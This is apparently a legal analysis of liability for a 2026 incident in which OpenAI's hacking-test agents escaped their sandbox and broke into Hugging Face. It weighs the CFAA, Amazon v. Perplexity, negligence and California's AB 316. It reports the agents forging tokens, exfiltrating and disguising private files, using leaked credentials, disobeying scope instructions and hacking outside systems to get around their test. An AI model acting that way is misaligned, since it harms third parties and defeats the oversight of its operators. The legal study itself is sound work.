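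In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the basic access offence, because it wanted to punish people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files, not those who did so by mistake. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the CFAA's rules on state of mind assume a human actor, and that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Their theory most needs an explanation of how a prosecutor would show that reckless testing amounts to intentional access, but they don't give one.

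Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to experience such an incident could say it didn't know its models would behave like that. After a second, third or fourth case, in his view, the conduct is at least knowing. This argument would be a serious problem for a company that ran the same test carelessly today, but it is less persuasive about 7 July, because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI then knew of an earlier attack on an outside organisation. Criminal lawyers also distinguish knowing that something might happen, which is closer to recklessness, from knowing that it is practically certain. Most of the provisions in question require intent, which is more demanding than either.

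Justice Department policy makes a federal charge even less likely. It requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. This requirement comes from the department's manual for prosecutors, which the department can change and which doesn't bind courts, though Johnson presents it as part of the statute. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute.

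### Who accessed Hugging Face?

Even if a prosecutor could get around the problem of intent, the statute punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and it isn't obvious who that was. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, a federal appeals court ruled on a related question in a case about online shopping.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, the Assistant, that can browse and buy things for the user. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to stop this access while the case continued. She thought Amazon would probably win because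 it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, vacated that order, partly because of how the Assistant works. According to the opinion, as excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), after the user asks for a product, the Assistant repeatedly takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. A separate Ballard Spahr alert on the ruling (2026) quotes two phrases that matter beyond shopping: the CFAA "contemplates access by a person", and the AI agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on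 Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Amazon's claim under California's own computer crime law failed for the same reasons.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents and the CFAA. The ruling is fairly narrow. The judges were deciding, before any trial, whether Amazon was likely to win, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) emphasises that they limited the holding to the facts before them.

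Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, connected the decision to OpenAI the next day. He wrote that if a person always does the accessing, the challenge is to work out which person. In the Amazon case, the candidates were the customer and Perplexity, and the court chose the customer. OpenAI's agents had no customer, and OpenAI wrote the instructions, ran the model and owned the machines where the traffic started.

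The ruling hurts OpenAI in one respect, because if an AI agent is a tool, OpenAI can't argue that the agent was the intruder and the company merely owned it. The CFAA's definition of a person includes corporations, so OpenAI itself could be the person behind the tool. A second Ropes & Gray piece, *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026), suggests that liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other company's servers. No user's device was involved at Hugging Face, so this reasoning also points towards the developer.

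The ruling helps OpenAI in another respect. The judges noted that the Assistant could not work wholly independently and relied on the user's direction. Someone who asks Comet to find a kettle on Amazon wants it to open Amazon's website. But OpenAI directed its agents at the software in ExploitGym, which they had permission to attack, and the agents chose Hugging Face themselves. A court that treated direction as essential might decide that nobody accessed Hugging Face within the meaning of the statute. That would be a strange result, given that 700 agents took part in the attack, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning makes it hard to rule out.

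More likely, a court would treat access by a company's software as access by the company, and then ask whether the company intended it. The Amazon ruling would then prevent OpenAI from arguing that it did not access the systems itself, but OpenAI could still use its main defence, that it did not intend the access.

### The worm that got out of hand

In August, security expert Bruce Schneier asked on Schneier on Security why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the incident differed from the much older case of the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped the lab.

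On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next across the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate how poor the security was, and he meant the program to spread unnoticed. But he misjudged how often it would copy itself onto already infected machines, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. A jury convicted him under the CFAA. On appeal, he argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the government had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. He was sentenced to a fine, community service and three years of probation, according to Harvard Law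 School's *We don't know what the risks are*.

Cohen and colleagues cite the Morris case because it resembles the Hugging Face intrusion in some ways. Morris gave his program no further directions after he released it, he was running a kind of security experiment, and the results went far beyond his plan. But he wrote the program to enter other people's computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common network software. OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox, although a bad one, to keep them out of other people's computers.

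Morris's case would be a much closer parallel if he had tested his worm on a private laboratory network, learned that it had once spread to other machines, patched the hole he knew about and then restarted it. No appeals court has decided a case like that. The Morris decision establishes that a person who intends to break in is responsible for damage he didn't intend, but it doesn't help a prosecutor when the break-in itself was unintended.

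The other precedent in the Ballard Spahr alert has the same limitation. In the civil case *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner sued because a remote software update had damaged the vehicle's system. A federal court in Georgia held that the owner had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires, even though the manufacturer hadn't meant to cause any damage. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to the cars. The court was also deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, and at that stage judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

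### How a company comes to intend something

Because a company has no mind of its own, US courts judge its intent by that of its employees. The basic rule comes from a 1909 Supreme Court case about illegal railway rebates, *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. A corporation is guilty if an employee, senior or not, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A prosecutor would therefore need to show that at least one person at OpenAI had the necessary intent.

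Some courts have gone further on knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, so the bank could be guilty even if no single employee knew all the facts. This could matter a good deal at OpenAI, where one team had seen the message board in May and responders had described the agents' route through the network in June. Together, those facts might show that the company knew it had a containment problem. They can't show that it wanted to get into Hugging Face, because it is much harder to attribute an intention to a company when nobody there had it.

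The agents themselves planned the break-in, in the sense that their written reasoning and messages set out what they were going to do. If a court treated them as employees, it could attribute that planning to OpenAI. This is less natural than the word "agent" makes it sound, because in law an agent is a person who has agreed to act on somebody else's behalf. The American Law Institute's standard restatement of US agency law, from 2006, specifically excludes computer programs and treats them as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways that nobody anticipated. The Ninth Circuit's description of the Perplexity agent as a tool is consistent with that.

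Even comparing the agents to employees might not be enough for a prosecutor to hold OpenAI criminally liable. The agents broke into Hugging Face to get around a test that OpenAI was relying on for accurate results. A human employee who hacked another company to cheat on an internal exam would be acting against the employer's interests, and the employer would have a decent argument that it shouldn't be criminally liable.

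Federal law also covers people who commit crimes through someone or something that isn't guilty. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is punishable as if he had done it. Classic examples are a smuggler who hides drugs in an unsuspecting traveller's luggage and a thief who sends a small child through a window. The rule would easily cover a criminal who told an AI agent to attack a company. Applying it to OpenAI raises the same problem as before, because "wilfully" requires a guilty person who caused the act.

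### Should prosecutors try anyway?

Most of the lawyers who have commented publicly think a conviction would be difficult. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* objects that the CFAA requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that OpenAI and the people who run it have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible. The experts in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, a September report for the Associated Press (Tucker, 2026), expected any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, partly because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack other networks.

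Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that if you own a tiger and don't lock the cage, you are responsible for what it does, even if you didn't want it to do anything bad. He added that he might not go so far as to call AI models unlocked tigers. The analogy makes a persuasive case for blame, but it describes a careless owner, and carelessly failing to contain something isn't an offence under the CFAA. It is a better argument for making OpenAI pay compensation than for prosecuting it.

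Bahrad Sokhansanj takes a middle position. In October, Sokhansanj (2026) observed in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that AI agents are testing that assumption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he sees a "colorable" argument for applying the CFAA, meaning one plausible enough for a court to take seriously, though judges would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. The Institute says he wants prosecutors to test that argument and Congress to amend the statute to explicitly cover developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

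The recommendation to Congress is the stronger of the two, because it would fix the right element of the offence, which is access. The current statute already covers recklessness about damage, and Sokhansanj's amendment would add recklessness about access. A prosecutor would then have to prove that someone at the company knew there was a serious risk of a break-in and ran the test anyway, which is generally what people who blame OpenAI have in mind. Congress couldn't apply the new offence to July's events, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

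The case for a test prosecution is weaker. A prosecution could produce a ruling, and the investigation alone would let prosecutors compel documents and testimony that OpenAI has no reason to volunteer. But when a criminal statute remains ambiguous, courts are supposed to favour the accused, so the ruling might well protect careless developers until Congress acts. Companies also tend to settle criminal investigations, which would leave the legal question unresolved. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, and a civil case could test some of the same questions with a lower standard of proof.

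Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". If the bill names operators as possible defendants but still requires them to have intended the access, it will change very little, because a company is already a "person" under the statute. Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. But an offence of reckless access wouldn't have to mention AI. It could apply equally to someone who releases an ordinary self-copying program and doesn't care where it goes.

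An offence like that could also be too broad. Johnson notes that security experts have made this complaint about the CFAA for years. AI agents are no longer confined to large laboratories, and a small business whose purchasing agent gets into a supplier's system shouldn't have to fear prosecution unless it had some reason to expect trouble. The requirement of conscious risk-taking gives some protection. Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision before they reduce an agent's safeguards. That record would help a company that considered the risk and took sensible precautions, but it would be strong evidence against one that identified the danger and went ahead regardless.

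### The executive order and the UK's version of the problem

Some lawyers expect more prosecutions because of *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues cite the order as a reason companies may now face criminal exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier.

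That overstates what the order can do. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to take first but can't change the elements of a crime, and Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* points out that this order creates no new offences. Its wording also suits a different kind of case, in which a person "utilizes AI" as a tool to break in illegally. It also mentions people who employ AI agents to take data unlawfully, but only if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Nobody has accused OpenAI of using Hugging Face's data that way.

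The UK has much the same gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers recklessly impairing a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. So British law, like the CFAA, covers recklessness about the consequences of an intrusion but not about whether one will occur. Mishcon de Reya sees a potential gap and asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers. Including negligence would go further than Sokhansanj's proposal, since it would criminalise people who never noticed the risk.

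### Investigations and charges by December 2026

Mills reported in mid-October 2026 that there had been no criminal charges against OpenAI or its staff, and none had become public by early December.

It is less clear whether federal agents are investigating the company. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that someone had notified the FBI of the intrusion before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done. At that point, Hugging Face was reporting an attack by unknown people. The FBI's director has since called autonomous attacks "the new frontier", according to Tucker, but neither the bureau nor the Justice Department has publicly confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

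State officials have been more active, using other kinds of law. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation in August, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported. His subpoena concerns consumer protection. Marshall's office wants to know whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Relying on consumer protection law avoids the question of who intended to access what.

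In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking about the breach (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). By the end of that month, OpenAI also faced a private lawsuit. The plaintiffs say the company is responsible for its agents' conduct and want a court order to stop them from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

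California followed its own inquiry with a lawsuit against OpenAI in mid-November. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. Because the suit is civil, the state won't have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

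## Who could recover damages, and on what grounds?

A victim who sues for damages has to prove less than a prosecutor does. The claim only has to be more likely true than not, and negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face probably has the best claim against OpenAI, because it suffered the largest known losses and OpenAI had several warnings. Its main obstacle would be the economic loss rule, which often bars negligence claims for purely financial harm.

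### What each victim lost

In its July disclosure, Hugging Face described the clean-up but gave no cost. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and brought in outside forensic specialists. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), reports that the company rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the systems, and staff struggled to tell it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. When in doubt, they rebuilt the system from a clean copy. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents also reached a stored file containing 136 keys, although Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations against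 its credential stores.

Hugging Face's users lost much less. OpenAI reports that one agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Another encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Both files contained material from CyberGym, the related benchmark. A benchmark becomes less useful for testing models if its solutions leak, so its owner could have a real loss that is hard to price. Most other users lost the time they spent replacing their access tokens and checking their accounts, as Hugging Face advised.

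The Modal customer whose application became the agents' outside base has a small claim, but has not been publicly named. Dubach notes that an unknown third party set up the application and labelled it CyberGym. The agents took full control of the customer's container, the walled-off space in which the application ran. The customer may have paid for computing time the agents used and for cleaning up afterwards.

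"Organization 1" is OpenAI's name for a company that stores software packages. One user's login had already leaked, and from 9 to 13 July the agents used that account to store stolen credentials and attack code. An agent running on GPT-5.6 also added a label to one of the software images there. OpenAI found no evidence that the company's data or systems were affected beyond the use of this account, so the account holder's loss is probably a few hours' work.

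### Suing under the hacking laws

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation sue for compensation and an injunction. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) lists investigation, repairs and lost business among the costs a victim might recover. The plaintiff must also show one of several harms listed in the statute, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

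Hugging Face would pass that threshold almost immediately. Losses under the statute include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Ten engineers at $100 an hour each would reach $5,000 in five hours. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit allowed prosecutors to count the hours of salaried staff whom the victim would have paid anyway. OpenAI might object that Hugging Face rebuilt machines that were clean, but rebuilding seems reasonable when nobody could tell which machines were clean. An ordinary user who spent an hour replacing a token would fall far short of $5,000, but the statute refers to losses to "1 or more persons", so users could try to combine their losses.

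The meaning of "damage" is less of an obstacle for a civil plaintiff than for a prosecutor under (a)(5), because a victim of simple unauthorised access can sue over loss alone. But the plaintiff still has to prove a violation, and every plausible violation requires somebody to have intended the access or the damage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue on theories of recklessness or foreseeability, but those theories face the same intent requirement as a prosecution. Section 1030(g) also rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, which OpenAI would surely cite against a plaintiff who argued that it had built a bad sandbox.

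Alston & Bird point to willful blindness, a doctrine under which a court treats people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps not to learn it. The publicly known facts about OpenAI don't fit this test very well. Its responders investigated the June alert and misjudged it, which looks more like carelessness. In addition, willful blindness substitutes for knowledge, but the CFAA's access offences require intent.

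It could matter more under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code. The statute covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The computer's owner or lessee can sue without showing a minimum loss and can recover the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. This statute is better for Hugging Face than the CFAA in almost every respect, but the company would still have to prove that somebody at OpenAI knew about the access or deliberately avoided knowing.

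Trespass to chattels is a much older claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. The interference must be intentional, but the defendant needn't have meant any harm. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired their functioning. Hugging Face could meet that standard, because it had to rebuild its machines before it could trust them again. The Modal customer might too, if the agents took up enough of the container's capacity. Intent is again the weak point, because OpenAI did not mean its agents to touch either system.

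### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

A plaintiff suing for negligence does not have to prove intent, only that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates. According to a Lawfare article on tort law and advanced AI, companies owe a general duty not to carelessly injure anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, or damage that person's property. Duties to avoid other kinds of injury are more limited.

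The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody aboard. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose that before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, OpenAI could have spent two weeks and $400,000 moving them to machines with no route to the internet. Suppose also that the move would have cut the chance of a break-in at an outside company from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and that a break-in would do $20 million of harm. The move would then have reduced expected harm by 4 per cent of $20 million, or $800,000. That is twice its cost, so a court using Hand's test would find OpenAI negligent. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented to illustrate the test.

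| Precaution | Cost | Fall in the chance of a break-in | Expected harm prevented | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the tests, given the earlier warnings | $400,000 | 4 percentage points | $800,000 | Yes |
| Moving the tests, had there been no warnings | $400,000 | 1 percentage point | $200,000 | No |
| Running monitoring software the company already has | $50,000 | 1 percentage point | $200,000 | Yes |

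The first two rows differ only in how likely a break-in looked, so the warnings of May and June matter a great deal to a negligence claim. OpenAI's lawyers are probably more worried about the third row. The company did not run its existing monitoring software on these tests, and leaving out a cheap precaution is hard to justify even when the risk is small.

OpenAI would argue that the harm had looked unlikely. No AI agent was publicly known to have broken out of a test and into another company, and OpenAI could say that it had fixed every flaw it had found. A jury would have to judge the risk as it looked on 7 July. Jurors in California wouldn't normally see Hand's formula, since the standard instruction asks what a reasonably careful person would have done. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and don't require the defendant to have predicted the exact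 route, so the unknown flaw in Artifactory is a weaker excuse than it sounds.

OpenAI could also argue that the victims were partly at fault. Hugging Face's servers ran code hidden in datasets that strangers had uploaded, and several users had left working credentials on the public internet. The agents broke in over a weekend, and Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests the old system was slower. California courts reduce a plaintiff's damages by its share of the fault, so these arguments might reduce an award to Hugging Face but wouldn't defeat the claim.

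### Would a better system prompt have been a reasonable precaution?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a task). In preliminary experiments with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of its level with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to test research models.

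This result would help a plaintiff argue negligence. Changing a prompt costs almost nothing, so if it reduced the risk a hundredfold, it would be an obvious precaution under Hand's test.

OpenAI would answer that the tests were supposed to measure the most its models could do. A production prompt encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harm, so a model might refuse a hacking task or give up early, and OpenAI would then underestimate how dangerous it was. A criminal who gets hold of the model won't include such a prompt. This is a good reason to leave out the full production prompt, but a much weaker reason to leave out a narrower instruction to attack only the assigned target and leave every other system alone, which shouldn't make the model any worse at exploiting that target.

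A prompt may not have been enough, however. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the published result doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. The reduction can be "over 100x", but that isn't an average across models and settings. A 100-fold reduction applied evenly to the 700 or so agents that joined the attack would have left about seven. Seven agents would have had far less help from one another, but a single agent was the first to run its own commands on a Hugging Face machine. These agents had also already disobeyed an instruction to use only the specified flaw. A court deciding what precaution OpenAI should have taken would do better to choose network isolation, which wouldn't have affected the measurement of hacking skill.

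### The economic loss rule

Even a plaintiff who proves carelessness can lose because of the kind of harm it suffered. Under the economic loss rule, people generally can't recover in negligence for financial losses that don't follow from an injury to themselves or their property. California's leading recent example is the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), which arose from a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, in 2015. Thousands of residents moved out for months, and local businesses lost their customers. The state's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not sue the gas company in negligence for lost income, because the leak had not physically damaged their property. The judges worried that if these businesses could claim, their suppliers could too, and there would be no sensible place to stop.

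OpenAI would say that Hugging Face is in the same position as the bakery. Hugging Face spent money on staff, specialists and new credentials, but no server broke. It may not even own some of the machines, since OpenAI's report describes agents moving through Hugging Face's accounts with public cloud providers, which rent out computers.

Hugging Face's best reply is that the agents entered and changed its own systems. Its position differs from that of a business that loses trade because of an accident next door, and allowing its claim wouldn't lead to endless others. The law is unsettled on whether altered software counts as damaged property, and courts have disagreed about it in insurance cases. A federal court in Arizona decided in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that a computer system suffers physical damage when it loses its data and functions. In *America Online v. St. Paul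 Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Those judges were interpreting insurance policies, but a court hearing Hugging Face's claim would face much the same question.

Some states also apply the rule less strictly. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees sue over a data breach that had cost them only money, because the employer's duty to protect their data did not come from a contract. California recognises an exception for certain special relationships, but it usually involves a transaction meant to benefit the plaintiff, which a secret hacking test is not.

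Hugging Face could avoid the problem by suing for breach of contract, since OpenAI was its customer. Contract law routinely compensates purely financial loss, and it mostly doesn't matter whether the breach was intentional. The outcome would depend on the companies' agreement, including any limit on damages and whether the research agents' conduct falls within it.

Hugging Face seems to have a reasonable chance of overcoming the rule if it claims the cost of restoring machines that the agents altered. Its users have a much harder case, except perhaps those whose private files the agents took.

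### Liability without carelessness

Jack Nelson's comparison of AI models with an unlocked tiger was an argument for strict liability, because the owner of a wild animal must pay for the harm it does no matter how securely it was caged. American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, considering whether the activity is uncommon and whether it remains highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants the law to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", an older term for abnormally dangerous.

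Hacking tests on a model trained never to give up are uncommon, but strict liability also requires that the activity remain dangerous even when done with reasonable care. OpenAI's account suggests that ordinary measures, such as cutting the network connection and watching the agents, would have greatly reduced the risk. That helps a negligence claim but weakens a strict liability claim. The usual modern formulation also requires a serious risk of physical harm, which again raises the question of whether a compromised server is physically harmed.

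There is also a policy reason to prefer negligence. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends it as the main basis for AI liability, partly because it takes account of the benefits a risky activity gives to other people. For example, the public is better off if a developer learns how well its model can hack before releasing it. A developer that has to pay for every accident might test less. But it might also build a better sandbox, which is what supporters of strict liability want, and a company that can estimate its risks can insure against them. The argument for negligence is strongest if courts are good at telling a careful test from a careless one, which would be difficult with technology this new and most of the evidence inside the company.

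Products liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Another Lawfare article traces the doctrine through *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which allowed an injured motorist to sue a carmaker he had no contract with, and argues that AI fits this history well. Hugging Face wouldn't need to be a customer, since courts also compensate injured bystanders. But the doctrine applies to products that somebody has sold or distributed, and OpenAI never offered the internal research model to the public. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but the copies in these tests ran without its normal safeguards and did a small part of the damage. Software developers have also long been protected because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world, according to a 2025 article in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy.

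A plaintiff might also try vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This doctrine has a gap when applied to AI agents, because an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of committing one. But it does apply to OpenAI's human staff, so if the engineers who restarted the tests were careless, OpenAI is liable for their carelessness, and Hugging Face would not have to sue them personally.

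### The defence that the AI acted on its own

A California law, AB 316, limits OpenAI's ability to avoid liability by arguing that its agents chose to attack Hugging Face. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI both developed and used the agents, so the law clearly covers it.

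In a negligence case, AB 316 mainly stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents were independent wrongdoers whose decisions broke the causal link between OpenAI's conduct and the harm. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of its case, including knowledge if it sues under section 502. OpenAI can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

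Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin went further in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that many laws make liability depend on intent, but AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. If courts applied these laws literally, a company could escape liability by using software for a job it would otherwise have given to a person. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law use objective standards of conduct instead. A court can ask whether behaviour was reasonable, or treat an actor as intending the foreseeable results of its actions, without knowing what anybody actually intended. The duties would fall on the people and companies that design and use the programs.

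An agent that logs in with other people's passwords and runs commands on another company's server has plainly acted unreasonably. It is harder to decide how much of that conduct to attribute to OpenAI. Holding a developer liable for every unreasonable act by its agent would be close to strict liability, because even a careful developer's agents will sometimes misbehave. If courts instead asked whether the developer took reasonable precautions, they would be applying ordinary negligence. Hugging Face would have a good case under either standard, but under the first it would not have to prove what OpenAI's staff should have done differently.

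Judges largely developed tort law themselves, so they can apply objective standards there fairly freely. They have much less freedom to do so under the CFAA, because Congress wrote an intent requirement into the statute.

### Is a frank postmortem evidence against its author?

Hugging Face could show a jury OpenAI's description of the June alert or its remark that early signals could have led to a quicker response. Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. But under the federal rules of evidence, a company's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent uses it. The METR and Redwood report is harder to use, since its authors don't speak for OpenAI and might have to testify.

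Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, and California has a similar rule. These rules are meant to keep companies from putting off repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them. A plaintiff therefore probably couldn't use OpenAI's new network restrictions to prove that the old ones were careless, but might be able to use them if OpenAI claimed that better restrictions had been impossible. Courts have often held that the rule doesn't cover the investigation that led to a repair. The system prompt experiment is an investigation, so a plaintiff could try to use it even if OpenAI has since changed its prompts.

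A plaintiff would want more than the published report. OpenAI says it hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way to keep the underlying material confidential, but this doesn't always work. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report that the bank had tried to withhold, because it would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

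OpenAI's report makes admissions, but it also calls the flaws in Artifactory "previously unknown" and the combination of events "rare and unexpected". Those phrases may be sincere, but a defence lawyer would also want them in a document that a jury might read.

The next company may publish less if plaintiffs can use its postmortem against it. The first lawsuit over the intrusion already quotes OpenAI's description of its test, as Constantin reported. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages cases, while leaving them free to prove the facts in other ways. A comparable rule for AI incidents would be worth having if it protected only the analysis in a postmortem. If it also protected the underlying facts, a developer could stop victims from using them in court by publishing them.

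### What Hugging Face asked for, and who has sued

Hugging Face had not publicly sued OpenAI by early December. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, made two requests of OpenAI in late July. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he wanted the company to publish the full record of what the agents did, and to provide "$100 million worth of computing power" so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. When TechSpot covered the demands, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either. The $100 million doesn't appear to be an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, and a court would not award computing power for a community project as damages.

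Delangue called the intrusion the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, while some security researchers blamed a badly configured test. The Next Web argues that if an engineer made a mistake, OpenAI owes an apology rather than a fund. In court, a mistake would probably strengthen the case for damages, because negligence depends on human error and a company's best defence is that it could not have foreseen what its machine did. Delangue himself moved towards blaming human error a few days later. In a CBS News interview on 2 August (*Transcript*, 2026), he compared the agents to a dishwasher that floods after somebody puts in the wrong product. He said that OpenAI's engineers had "made some mistakes", and that companies must be accountable for their agents. He again asked for the agents' records, which would help to show whether a person, the system or the AI was at fault, and would be extremely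 useful in a lawsuit.

He hasn't publicly given up the right to sue. Hugging Face must file a CFAA claim within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage, which gives it until about July 2028. By then, Nvidia may be making the decision. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 3 September that Nvidia would buy the company for $13 billion. Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, and a damages claim of a few million dollars might not be worth a dispute with a customer of that size. The two sides could also settle privately.

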